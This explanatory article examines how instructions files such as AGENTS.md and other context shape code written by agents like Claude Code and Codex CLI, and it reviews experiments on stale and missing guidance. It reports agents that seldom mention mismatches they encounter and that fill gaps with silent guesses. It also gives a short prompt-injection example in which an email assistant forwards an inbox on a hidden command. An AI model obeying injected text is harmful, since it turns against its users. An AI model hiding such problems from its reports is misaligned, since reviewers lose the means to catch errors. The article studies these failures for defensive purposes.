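# How the quality of the context engineers supply affects the code that AI agents write

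## How a coding agent receives information about a project

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools to read and edit a project's files, run commands and test its own changes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two widely used examples. The agent begins a session with no experience of the project, so it relies on text that includes a description of the task, the existing code, and usually a standing file of instructions with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Engineers write much of this text, and many of them believe that automation amplifies whatever assumptions it contains, producing reliable code when the guidance is good and repeating the same error when it is bad. Whether they are right depends partly on how the text reaches the model, since models do not give all text the same weight.

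The context is all the text available to the model when it acts. The harness is the software around the model that assembles this text and carries out the model's actions. In its glossary for Claude Code, Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The model can only produce text, so to open a file it writes a request. The harness then opens the file and adds the contents to the context, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

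### One session from start to finish

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a simulated session in which a developer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. It gives illustrative sizes in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

Before the developer types anything, the harness loads about 7,850 tokens. The system prompt, which holds the harness maker's instructions on tools, behaviour and formatting, takes up 4,200. Notes from earlier sessions, facts about the machine and lists of available extensions add 1,530. The user-level file, which applies to all of one developer's projects, then adds 320, and the project's instructions file, which the whole team shares, adds 1,800. The developer's request adds one sentence of 45 tokens.

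The model then opens the main login file, a module that file imports, a third file further along the same path and the existing tests, which total 6,900 tokens. It also searches the project for one function name. During this process, the harness adds two short rule files that the team had tied to particular folders or file types. The model then makes its first edits, correcting the order of steps in the login code and adding a test for the bug. Finally, it runs the test suite and reports back.

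Few other things an engineer can write about a project reach the model as often as the instructions file. Each new session starts with an empty context, and the harness loads the file again. When the context fills up during a session, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit instructions the developer gave only in conversation, but it reloads the instructions file at the project's root from disk. Most helper agents that the main agent starts for side tasks also load their own copy.

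### Who controls each part of the context

*Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, classifies each piece of context by whether the model, a human or the agent software decides to load it. The memo covers configuration features, but the same distinction applies to everything the model draws on. It also helps to consider who wrote the text.

| Kind of context | Who writes it | Who decides that the model gets it |
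|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The maker of the harness | The harness, on every request |
| Standing instructions | The developer (user-level file) or the team (instructions file) | The harness, at the start of a session |
| Task description | Whoever gives the agent the task | The same person |
| Existing code | Everyone who has worked on the project, earlier agents included | Mostly the model, when it chooses which files to open |
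| Other tool output: test results, error messages, web pages | Programs, and for web pages, strangers | Mostly the model, when it chooses what to run or fetch |
| Memorised knowledge | The company that trained the model | Nobody; it is always there |

Knowledge the model memorised in training also affects its work, though it is not context in the strict sense because it isn't in the text the model is given. This knowledge can be out of date. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found that the development server of Next.js, a web framework, adds a note to some projects' instructions files warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training.

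Engineers directly control the standing instructions and the task description. They also control the existing code, though changing it takes far longer than changing a line of instructions. They have little control over the system prompt, which also contains assumptions that can be wrong for a given project. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the system prompt for the company's own Claude Code used to tell the agent to write no comments in code by default, which was bad guidance for some requests.

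### A sample instructions file

An instructions file is ordinary text. This invented one belongs to a small web shop written in Python:

```
# AGENTS.md

- Run `make check` before you finish. It builds the package and runs the tests.
- Give every public function type annotations.
- Never edit files in `migrations/` by hand.
- Store prices as integers, in cents.
```

The file opens with a build command. The line on type annotations is a convention, a choice about how the team wants its code to look, and the line on `migrations/` is a prohibition. The line on prices describes how the shop's code stored prices when somebody wrote the line, though it also looks like a convention. If the shop begins to sell in Kuwait, where the dinar divides into 1,000 fils, and the developers move every module to Python's `Decimal` type, the line will be false. It will still read as a command, and its wording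 won't show that the code has changed.

A stale instruction is one that was correct when written but that a later code change made wrong. Some are harder to notice than others. If someone renames `make check`, the agent gets an error message the first time it tries the old name. If a stale line tells the agent to store prices in cents, it may get no error until its code runs with the rest of the shop's code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, propose that models should obey rules for the agent but check descriptions of the code against the code itself. By Zarzycki's classification, about three in ten statements in an average file are descriptions. The true share is probably higher, because a line worded like the one on prices would tend to count as a rule.

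### How the file enters the conversation

Codex CLI and Claude Code both begin by collecting instruction files. Codex CLI takes the user-level file first, then at most one file from each folder on the path from the project's root to the folder where the developer started it. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it joins these files into one text and stops adding files when the text reaches 32 KiB, a limit the developer can raise. Anthropic's documentation describes much the same order for Claude Code, which also loads files from a subfolder when the model opens something there.

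The two companies differ on what happens when files conflict. OpenAI says the file closer to the working folder overrides the earlier one because it appears later in the combined text. Anthropic says Claude may follow either rule when a user-level rule conflicts with a project rule. The mechanism is nearly the same in both cases, though. The harness passes both lines to the model, which has to resolve the conflict itself.

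Models receive their context as labelled messages. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual types: system messages from the maker of an application, user messages from the person using it, the model's own output, and tool output. Claude Code and Codex CLI both insert the instructions file as a user message ahead of the task, rather than in the system prompt, so the model receives it in the same form as text the developer typed.

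Claude Code and Codex CLI put different wording around a project's instruction files. Xu and Wu report that Claude Code adds a preamble under which the files take precedence over the model's defaults and the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI heads the message with "AGENTS.md instructions for" and the project's path, and wraps the contents in a tag named INSTRUCTIONS, without similar emphasis. Claude Code's preamble is much stronger than Anthropic's guidance to users, which is that Claude treats the file as context rather than enforced configuration and that strict compliance is not guaranteed. For an action that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that the harness itself runs at a fixed point.

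On some models, however, Claude Code sends the file as a separate system-role message instead of a user message, according to Anthropic's glossary. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that the model treats text in such a message as a system instruction, so the file may influence those models even more.

Existing code usually reaches the model as tool output. A project can be many times larger than the context, and the harness cannot determine in advance which files are relevant to a task, so the model requests the files it needs. A developer can also paste code into the request, or import a file through CLAUDE.md so that it loads with the instructions, but in an ordinary session most of the code arrives in neither way. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* mentions user messages that carry tool results, so the label on the text inside a message, rather than the message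 type, distinguishes this code from instructions.

### The instruction hierarchy

These labels matter because developers train models to give system and user instructions more weight than text that tools return. This ordering is called the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) formalizes it for any number of levels. When instructions from two levels conflict, the model must follow the more privileged level, and when they are compatible, it must follow both. The paper uses five levels, from most to least privileged: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, per-user configuration, the user's message, and data and tool output. An instructions file that arrives as a user message therefore ranks one level above the code.

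Ranking instructions is meant to make models more secure. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to counter prompt injection, an attack in which a stranger hides a command in material that the model will read. In their example, an email assistant opens a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and obeys it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it had never seen those that did not. They also trained it to ignore every instruction found in a web page. The model became much harder to attack, even with attacks absent from the training data, but it sometimes refused harmless requests. OpenAI has since written a similar ordering, called the Chain of Command, into the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model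 Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level.

In the web shop example, after the move to `Decimal`, the line about cents reaches the model as an instruction from the user's side. The modules that contradict it arrive as tool output, which the model has been trained to distrust as a source of orders. Xu and Wu argue that this is why agents follow outdated files over the code in front of them. However, the hierarchy is defined only for conflicts between instructions, and a line of Python that stores a `Decimal` is evidence of what the project does rather than an instruction. Xu and Wu infer that the ranking carries over to evidence from how agents behaved in experiments with outdated files. The inference is plausible, but they did not test it directly by comparing models trained with and without the hierarchy.

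### From tool-specific files to AGENTS.md

At first, each tool had its own instruction file. Cursor read `.cursorrules`, GitHub Copilot read `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, Windsurf read `.windsurfrules` and Claude Code read `CLAUDE.md`. A team whose members used several tools had to maintain several copies of the same guidance and make each correction in every copy.

AGENTS.md appeared in August 2025 as a common format. It came out of work by OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Amp and Factory. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now manages it. The format's website describes it as "a README for agents", written in Markdown with no required fields. According to the site, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, and the user's chat instructions override everything. These rules are conventions and, as with the merging of files, whether they are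 followed depends largely on the model.

For about a year, Claude Code did not support AGENTS.md, although users asked for it, and many projects made do with a CLAUDE.md that pointed to an AGENTS.md. Version 2.1.277 added support on 18 September 2026. By then, most newly adopting projects in Zarzycki's census already started with AGENTS.md. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one for personal notes stops the team's AGENTS.md from loading on that machine. Two colleagues with the same code can therefore end up giving their agents different instructions.

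Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, objects to giving all agents a shared file. He argues that planning, coding and reviewing agents need different guidance, and that a reviewer that receives the coding agent's instructions also adopts its framing. Kogen, the product he writes for, gives each role its own instructions.

### Grading by hidden tests

Most experiments on agents and their context need to check automatically whether the agent's code works, and they usually do this with tests that the agent never sees. A test is a small program that calls the project's code and checks the result. For the web shop, a test might apply a 10% discount to a price of 20 euros and check that the result is 18. The experimenter leaves these tests out of the agent's copy of the project, and a script adds and runs them after the agent has finished. The task counts as solved only if every test passes,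 and the success rate is the share of tasks that the agent solves.

Experimenters often take their tasks from a project's history. They pick a past change, restore the code to its state before that change, give the agent the original request, and grade the result with the tests that came with the real change. This works only if the request specifies what the tests check. If a test calls a function named `apply_discount` and that name isn't in the request, a good solution can fail.

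Xu and Wu wrote their own projects and took the usual precautions in testing. Each run started from a fresh copy of the project, with a prompt that contained only the feature request. Afterwards, they restored the project's original test files, in case the agent had changed them, and ran them to check that existing code still worked. They also ran held-out tests to check that the new feature worked as requested. Because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, they ran each project twice for every agent and condition.

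Hidden tests measure what code does when it runs, but many lines in an instructions file concern other things. A discount function without type annotations returns the same price as one with them, so it passes the tests even though it breaks a rule in the sample file. Experimenters who want to know whether agents follow instructions therefore measure compliance separately, as the share of applicable cases in which the agent's work follows an instruction. Xu and Wu used a script that sorted each choice in the new code by whether it matched the instructions file, the existing code or neither. An agent can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, code that stores prices in cents follows the sample file's line on prices but fails a hidden test that supplies a `Decimal` and checks that the code returns one.

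## The claim that automation amplifies the assumptions it is given

An ambient assumption is something that people take for granted about a project or its surroundings and that shapes the work without anyone checking it for each task. A team may have written it down, as the web shop did with its line about storing prices in cents, or it may never have come up, as when everyone on the team knows that the shop sells only in euros. The claim is that automation amplifies such assumptions, true or false, meaning that their consequences spread further or grow larger when agents do the work than when people do.

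The phrase "ambient assumptions" has no known author, though similar warnings are common in software engineering. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* warns that running several agents at once without the right infrastructure produces unreliable output and "amplifies technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts create later. Google's DORA survey of software teams also describes AI as an amplifier. These statements don't specify what is amplified. It could be the effect of each piece of guidance, the number of times an error occurs, or the chance that nobody notices it, and evidence for one of these may not be relevant to the others.

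### Three readings of the claim

On the sensitivity reading, the quality of the code rises and falls with the quality of the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes the strong claim that what the model can see in its context primarily determines the quality of every response. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes taking apart a working agent system and finding that every significant design choice was a decision about context. But that is an observation about how to describe such systems, and it doesn't show how much the output changes when the context does.

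*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) reports a small test in which an agent worked on eight programming tasks, either from the code alone or with a richer setup. The richer setup retrieved the team's recorded product decisions, wrote a specification first and let the agent consult the records as it worked. Compliance with the team's decisions was 49 percentage points higher with this setup, and most of the gap came from decisions that the code did not reveal. Because the setup changed several things at once, we cannot tell from this result how much of the gain came from the extra context.

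On the repetition reading, amplification means that one false assumption recurs in every session that loads it. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of instruction files in public repositories, contrasts prompts, which usually serve a single task, with files that shape an agent's behaviour across sessions. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, compare a stale instruction to a debt. The principal is the one-line edit that would correct it, and the interest is the extra work in each session that uses the line. A developer who finds that a command no longer works will probably remember it the next day, but an agent starts again from the same file unless the harness has saved a note.

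Lost interception means that an agent acts on an assumption that a person doing the work would have noticed and questioned. Milestone, a company that sells software for managing AI coding, argues that AI turns vague intentions into plausible code so quickly that people no longer have to confront the gaps in their assumptions. In *Optimizing Your Codebase for AI Coding Agents*, Gustafson traces several failures to assumptions that his team had never written down. In one, an agent spent more than 15 minutes deliberating over whether to process test data because the instructions did not cover it. That agent noticed the gap, but an agent that fills a gap with a plausible guess gives the team no sign that anything was missing.

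The sensitivity reading can be true even if the lost interception reading is false. This would happen if an agent followed accurate guidance closely but stopped to report any line of guidance that the code contradicted.

### Origins in research on automation

The worry that automation will act on a wrong assumption before anyone catches it is much older than coding agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that plays a war game under rules that do not match what its country wants. It might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, call this literal-minded automation. Such a system cannot check whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so actions that suit the model can be harmful in reality. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of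 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

The best-known version of the argument is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). Writing mainly about industrial process plants, she observed that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators must still watch for failures and take over when one occurs, and automation makes this harder. People cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and their skills decline when they do not use them. A computer also makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so an operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly and can judge only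 whether its decisions look acceptable. Automatic controls may also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is out of control.

An engineer who writes an instructions file resembles Bainbridge's designer, and the developer who reviews the agent's code resembles her operator. Her point about real time applies less to code, since a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a change before accepting it. But the reviewer did not write the code and has to judge it without having worked through the problem, so her point about acceptability applies better. Bainbridge gave no figures for designers' errors. She wrote that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish it because it was hard to interpret.

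The psychologist James Reason later agreed, in 1990, that automation shifts error from the operator to designers, maintenance staff and supervisors, according to slides from GSAW (2013), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems. The slides add that automation can often increase the impact of error, which comes close to the modern claim. Earl Wiener, who studied automation on airliners, made a similar point in a maxim printed in Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013): "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors."

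Experiments support the part of the argument about monitoring. *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review by Parasuraman and Riley, describes a flight simulator experiment in which people detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines manually. They detected far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had other tasks, but nearly all when monitoring was their only task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported a study in which student volunteers who received deliberately false prompts from a computer had an error rate of about 65%, even though the flight instruments contradicted the prompts. Neither experiment involved programmers, and people's other tasks greatly affected detection in the simulator, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how many errors a code reviewer would miss.

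Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that misunderstandings between pilots and automation occurred occasionally but seldom had serious consequences, largely because of the pilots' expertise. Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without immediate directions, the crew misunderstood how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing. A coding agent that takes dozens of steps from a one-sentence request is designed to act without immediate directions. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, extends the argument to AI agents and warns that more capable agents will cause greater harm when they misbehave.

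This research supports the claim only for mistaken assumptions. It explains how a designer's mistake can escape the people meant to catch it, but gives little reason to expect that better guidance will produce better work. That expectation comes mostly from recent writing on context engineering, the practice of choosing what information a model receives.

### A simple model

A short formula shows how the readings fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It counts the wrong edits that remain in a project because of one false assumption:

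**uncaught wrong edits = sessions × share of tasks that reach the assumption × share of those in which the agent follows it × share not caught**

Suppose the web shop has moved to `Decimal` but left the line about cents in its instructions file, and its developers then run 400 agent sessions with one task each. If 30% of the tasks involve storing prices, 120 sessions reach the line. If the agent follows it in 90% of those, it makes 108 wrong edits. If the agent's own checks, the tests and the reviewers together catch half of these, 54 remain:

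400 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 54

How often agents repeat an assumption depends on the number of sessions and the share of tasks that involve it. A line that an agent loads may have no effect on its work. Mehtiyev and colleagues gave agents bug-fixing tasks in projects whose instructions files contained a real stale line. When the line gave an old test command, agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs. When it gave the old location of a piece of code that no task required, they used that location in none of 84 runs.

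Sensitivity concerns how often the agent follows the assumption and how much that changes with the context. Without the line, the agent might still store prices in cents in 20% of the relevant sessions, perhaps because it copied an old example. That would leave 12 uncaught errors, so the line would have caused the other 42.

Lost interception means that a larger share of wrong edits goes uncaught. If programmers doing the same work let through only 10% of the 108 wrong edits, about 11 would remain instead of 54. This is the only reading on which the agent is less reliable than a person who starts from the same assumption. Doubling the number of sessions doubles the uncaught errors but leaves their rate at 13.5% of sessions.

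The formula also treats the false line as permanent. Suppose instead that the sessions run one after another and a developer corrects the line as soon as anyone catches an error. With a 50% chance of catching each error, an average of one error goes uncaught before the correction. If only one catch in ten leads to a correction, the average rises to about ten. In this example, correcting the line quickly matters more than a moderate change in any of the shares.

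Agents do not seem to make these repairs by default. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents used an outdated path in 133 of the runs with a stale line, but mentioned the mismatch in their final response in only 21. They never edited the instructions file in the study's 732 runs. The task was to fix a bug, so this doesn't show what they would do if a developer asked them to maintain the file.

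### Results that would count against each reading

| Reading | Part of the model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share in which the agent follows the assumption | The same agent does equally well on the same tasks whether the context is accurate, missing or false |
| Repetition | The number of sessions and the share of tasks that reach the assumption | A false line rarely causes the same error twice, or teams correct it soon after it becomes false |
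| Lost interception | The share not caught | Programmers working from the same false assumption let through as many errors as agents do |

Whether sensitivity holds may depend on what the experimenter measures. Hidden tests miss many broken conventions, so sensitivity could hold for compliance with conventions but not for the success rate.

Studying how agents repeat errors requires two kinds of evidence. Experimenters can run the same task many times with the same false line in the context to see whether the error recurs. They have to use the history of real projects to learn how long such lines last, because an experiment sets that duration in advance.

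The lost interception reading, that agents miss false assumptions programmers would have caught, is the hardest to test because it compares agents with people. An experiment that includes only agents can measure how many false assumptions they miss, but not whether programmers would have caught more. It could still refute the reading if agents caught nearly all of them, because programmers could not have caught many more.

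### Whether an agent can correct a false assumption itself

Unlike the automatic controls in Bainbridge's plants, a coding agent can compare its instructions with the system it is working on. The line about cents is false, but a single search would find the modules that use `Decimal`. If agents routinely make such checks, a false line wastes some time but leaves no wrong edits, and a true line saves only the search. Both halves of the claim would then be much weaker, and they would weaken further as models improved.

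Common advice to engineers already relies on agents' ability to infer context from code. The Claude documentation, as Software Mansion's *Towards Self-Improvement* quotes it, recommends leaving out anything the agent can work out from the code, along with information that changes frequently. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends including what the agent cannot safely assume. One of its examples is a Google Workspace repository whose context file explains that the code is a collection of independent samples rather than a single application.

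The results from Mehtiyev and colleagues partly support the objection. Agents that used an outdated path found a working alternative in 130 of 133 runs, usually within a few steps, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. However, the outdated lines named folders that no longer existed, so agents could discover the problem by trying to use them. The line about cents would give no such early warning. Xu and Wu found that agents followed outdated files over the code in conflicts that also gave no early warning.

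Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Developers of language models face a similar difficulty because they train models to give instructions more weight than tool output, while the objection depends on those models noticing in tool output that an instruction is wrong.

Reading the code also doesn't help when the relevant fact isn't in it. Meta (2026) describes a data pipeline in which two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and swapping them produces wrong output without raising an error. The pipeline also contains dozens of values marked "deprecated" that nobody may remove, because the format of the company's data depends on them. An agent that relied on the label could easily conclude that they were safe to delete. Researchers have since coined the term "coherence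 debt" for the number of such missing facts.

To determine how far the objection holds, experimenters need tasks in which the instructions are false, the code contradicts them, and hidden tests fail if the agent follows them. They also need to record whether the agent opened the contradicting code. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow an automated cue without consulting the evidence against it from people who know of that evidence and follow the cue anyway. If agents fail because they never look at the contradicting code, more thorough searching should help. If they read it and still follow the instructions, the remedy has to change how they weigh the code against the instructions. Running the same tasks on successive models would show whether the errors decline as capability grows.

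## Experiments comparing agents with and without an instructions file

The most direct test of the sensitivity reading, that better context yields better code, is to give an agent the same tasks with and without a project's instructions file and compare success rates. Researchers who did this in 2026 mostly found little difference. The files did change how the agents worked, but the researchers disagree about whether this made the work cheaper or more expensive.

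### The ETH Zurich trial

The best-known of these experiments, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), comes from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai and used two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, is a standard set of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. The developers of those projects haven't written instructions files, and models may have memorised parts of the code. The researchers therefore built a second set, CTXbench, from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. They started with 5,694 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and kept 138 that they could turn into automatically graded tasks.

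Many of these pull requests had poor descriptions and no tests, so a language model wrote a detailed description of each task and was told not to reveal the solution. It also wrote hidden tests that failed on the old code and passed on the real change. The researchers inspected all 138 tasks and loosened the tests for 25 of them, where the tests required details missing from the description. On average, the tests exercised 75% of the code that the real change modified.

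Four agents attempted each task once in each condition. Some runs had no instructions file, and others had a file that the agent had generated with its maker's recommended setup command. On CTXbench, the agents also worked with the developers' own file, as it stood before the real change. The success rates on CTXbench were as follows:

| Harness and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
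|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The average success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with no file (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. With generated files, the success rate was lower than with no file, by about 2 points on CTXbench and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither difference was statistically significant. Agents succeeded more often with the developers' files than with the generated ones, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence that who writes the file matters, because the p-value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05 and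 the comparison is one of several.

Most of the average gain from developers' files came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest of the four models, which improved by 7.9 points. The other three gained half a point on average, and one of them, Sonnet 4.5, did slightly worse with the files. Weaker models may have more to gain from guidance, but each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences between the models' gains could be due to chance.

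Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, found a clearer gain with another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the model solved 25.5% of the tasks without guidance and 28.3% with a generated file. They then refined the file by having the model attempt invented bug-fixing tasks and adding guidance wherever it failed, which raised the success rate to 33.0%. The model solved more tasks because it reached the right file more often and so produced more patches that the tests could grade. The share of those patches that were correct stayed at about 59%. However, the researchers limited the model's context to 16,000 tokens, which left it little room to explore. A stronger model with a larger context may not need the same guidance.

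Gloaguen and colleagues changed how they described their result as they revised the paper. The abstract of the February 2026 version said that the files "tend to *reduce* task success rates", and the press widely reported this as evidence of harm. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (2026) said that the files may often hinder agents, and the headline of The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* added that they "may even hurt performance". The abstract for the ICLR conference instead says "no improvement", and the revised paper reports no significant effect on success. People who cite the study as proof that instructions files make agents worse are relying on the earlier wording.

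### How the files changed the agents' work

The agents failed to improve even though they followed the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times when it did not. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched more and opened more files. Generated files added between two and four steps per task on average, and developers' files added about three.

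Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. To see which parts of a generated file mattered, they removed one section at a time and ran GPT-5.2 on the tasks again. Without the section on testing, the average cost of a task fell by 21% on CTXbench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, while the agent's success rate on the hidden tests did not change significantly. A team might still want the extra work that section prompts, since developers who merge an agent's change have no hidden tests to check it.

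Many instructions files also include an overview of the project, meant to help the agent find the relevant files. Eight of the 12 files written by developers had one, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. The researchers counted how many steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the real change had modified. Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones meaningfully reduced that number. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an instructions file, because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already loaded it.

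An agent can list a project's folders and read its documentation, so an overview may add nothing. To test this, the researchers deleted the documentation and example code after generating the instructions files, then reran three of the agents, leaving out Claude Code because of its cost. These agents did 2.7% better on average with the generated files than without them, and also better than with the developers' files. An overview may therefore be useful in a poorly documented project, even though it was redundant in these projects when their documentation was available.

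The task description had a much larger effect. When the researchers had a model rewrite SWE-bench descriptions with the method they had used for CTXbench, GPT-5.2's success rate without an instructions file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the real change, so it may have included details an engineer would not know before doing the work. Even so, the comparison suggests that testing instructions files alone can miss much of the effect of context.

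### How large an effect the trials could have missed

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists three possible causes of a "no significant effect" result: the average effect may be small, gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others, or the experiment may be unable to detect the effect. An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish between them.

Equivalence bounds help researchers judge how large an effect could be. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 10 points, and calculates the range of true effects compatible with the data. If the whole range lies between −10 and +10 points, any effect is probably smaller than the margin. In the ETH Zurich trial, a gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 corresponds to a 95% range of roughly −1 to +6 points, assuming a two-sided test. A modest average benefit from developers' files is therefore quite possible, but a large one is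 unlikely on tasks and models like these.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, calculated such bounds for two newer agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. The tasks came from three Python projects: the package manager pdm, the specialised compiler opshin and a Firebase cloud library. Each agent worked under three conditions: no project guidance, the full text of AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of short wiki pages with a hint to consult them when needed. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times each per condition, for a total of 288 graded runs.

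Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without guidance and 55.6% with either the full file or the wiki pages. Codex passed 58.8% without guidance, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the wiki pages. None of these differences was significant. By Khatri's bounds, the true differences are smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

These bounds are less reliable than they look because the experiment had little statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment with 17 tasks and three repeats detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. He estimates that detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take 120 to 200 tasks. Increasing the repeats from three to ten raised his simulated power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, although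 he concludes that extra repeats barely help.

The experiment could easily miss a 30-point effect, yet its bounds are within 10 points because most tasks either passed every time or failed every time, whatever guidance the agent had. The measured differences were therefore close to zero. Another sample of 17 tasks might include more that an agent solves only sometimes, where guidance has the most room to matter, so Khatri calls the bounds descriptive. He also looked at four tasks that were borderline for Codex. Codex passed 58% of those runs without guidance and 42% with it, but that is a difference of only two runs out of 12 per condition.

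Khatri then examined near misses, in which an agent failed between one and four of the hidden tests, to see whether one more fact about the project would have changed the result. He judged that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. On one opshin task, for example, the agent built a whole optimisation step but left a bug in it. A Firebase task required the agent to refresh login tokens before they expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure.

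Skill and knowledge are not always easy to separate. An engineer who knew that the team wanted tokens refreshed in advance could have written this in the task description or the instructions file. Khatri attributes another near miss to the "exact behavioral specification", which an engineer can also write down. His finding is more convincing as a claim about existing files, which mostly describe general conventions and so contain little about the particular point where an agent fails. He tested this by rerunning two of the near misses, with 36 runs across both agents, and the real AGENTS.md never turned a failing task into a passing one. On the token task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts without guidance, one of three with the full file and none of three with the wiki pages, but three attempts each are too few to show that the guidance did harm.

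### The dispute over cost and speed

In the ETH Zurich trial, generated files raised the cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXbench. The developers' files raised it by about 19% on average. All three increases were statistically significant.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that the agent ran faster and produced less output with an instructions file. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 pull requests from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. Each pull request changed at most 100 lines in at most five files. With the file, the median running time fell by about 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by about 17%. The researchers did not grade whether the code worked. They inspected 50 of the tasks to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt, but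 an agent that skipped some necessary work would still look efficient on these measures.

A smaller test also found savings. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026), writing for the foundation that manages the format, gave GitHub Copilot's command-line agent two tasks in one project, with and without a 12-line file. In a single run of the harder task, the agent was 44% slower and cost 41% more with the file. But when she then ran each condition five times, the median results were better with the file on both tasks.

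| Trial | Agent | Change with an instructions file |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Four agents | Cost up 19% to 23% on average |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | Median running time down 29%, output tokens down 17% |
| Khatri | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6; Codex, GPT-5.5 | No general change; Claude Code about 24% faster on one project |
| Griffiths | GitHub Copilot CLI | Median running time down 27% on one task, costs down about 10% on the other |

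Griffiths's reversal shows that a single run can mislead, but variation between runs does not explain the main disagreement. Gloaguen and colleagues ran each agent only once per task in each condition, but they averaged over hundreds of tasks, and the increase they found is so consistent that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The savings in running time and output tokens that Lulla and colleagues found were also statistically significant.

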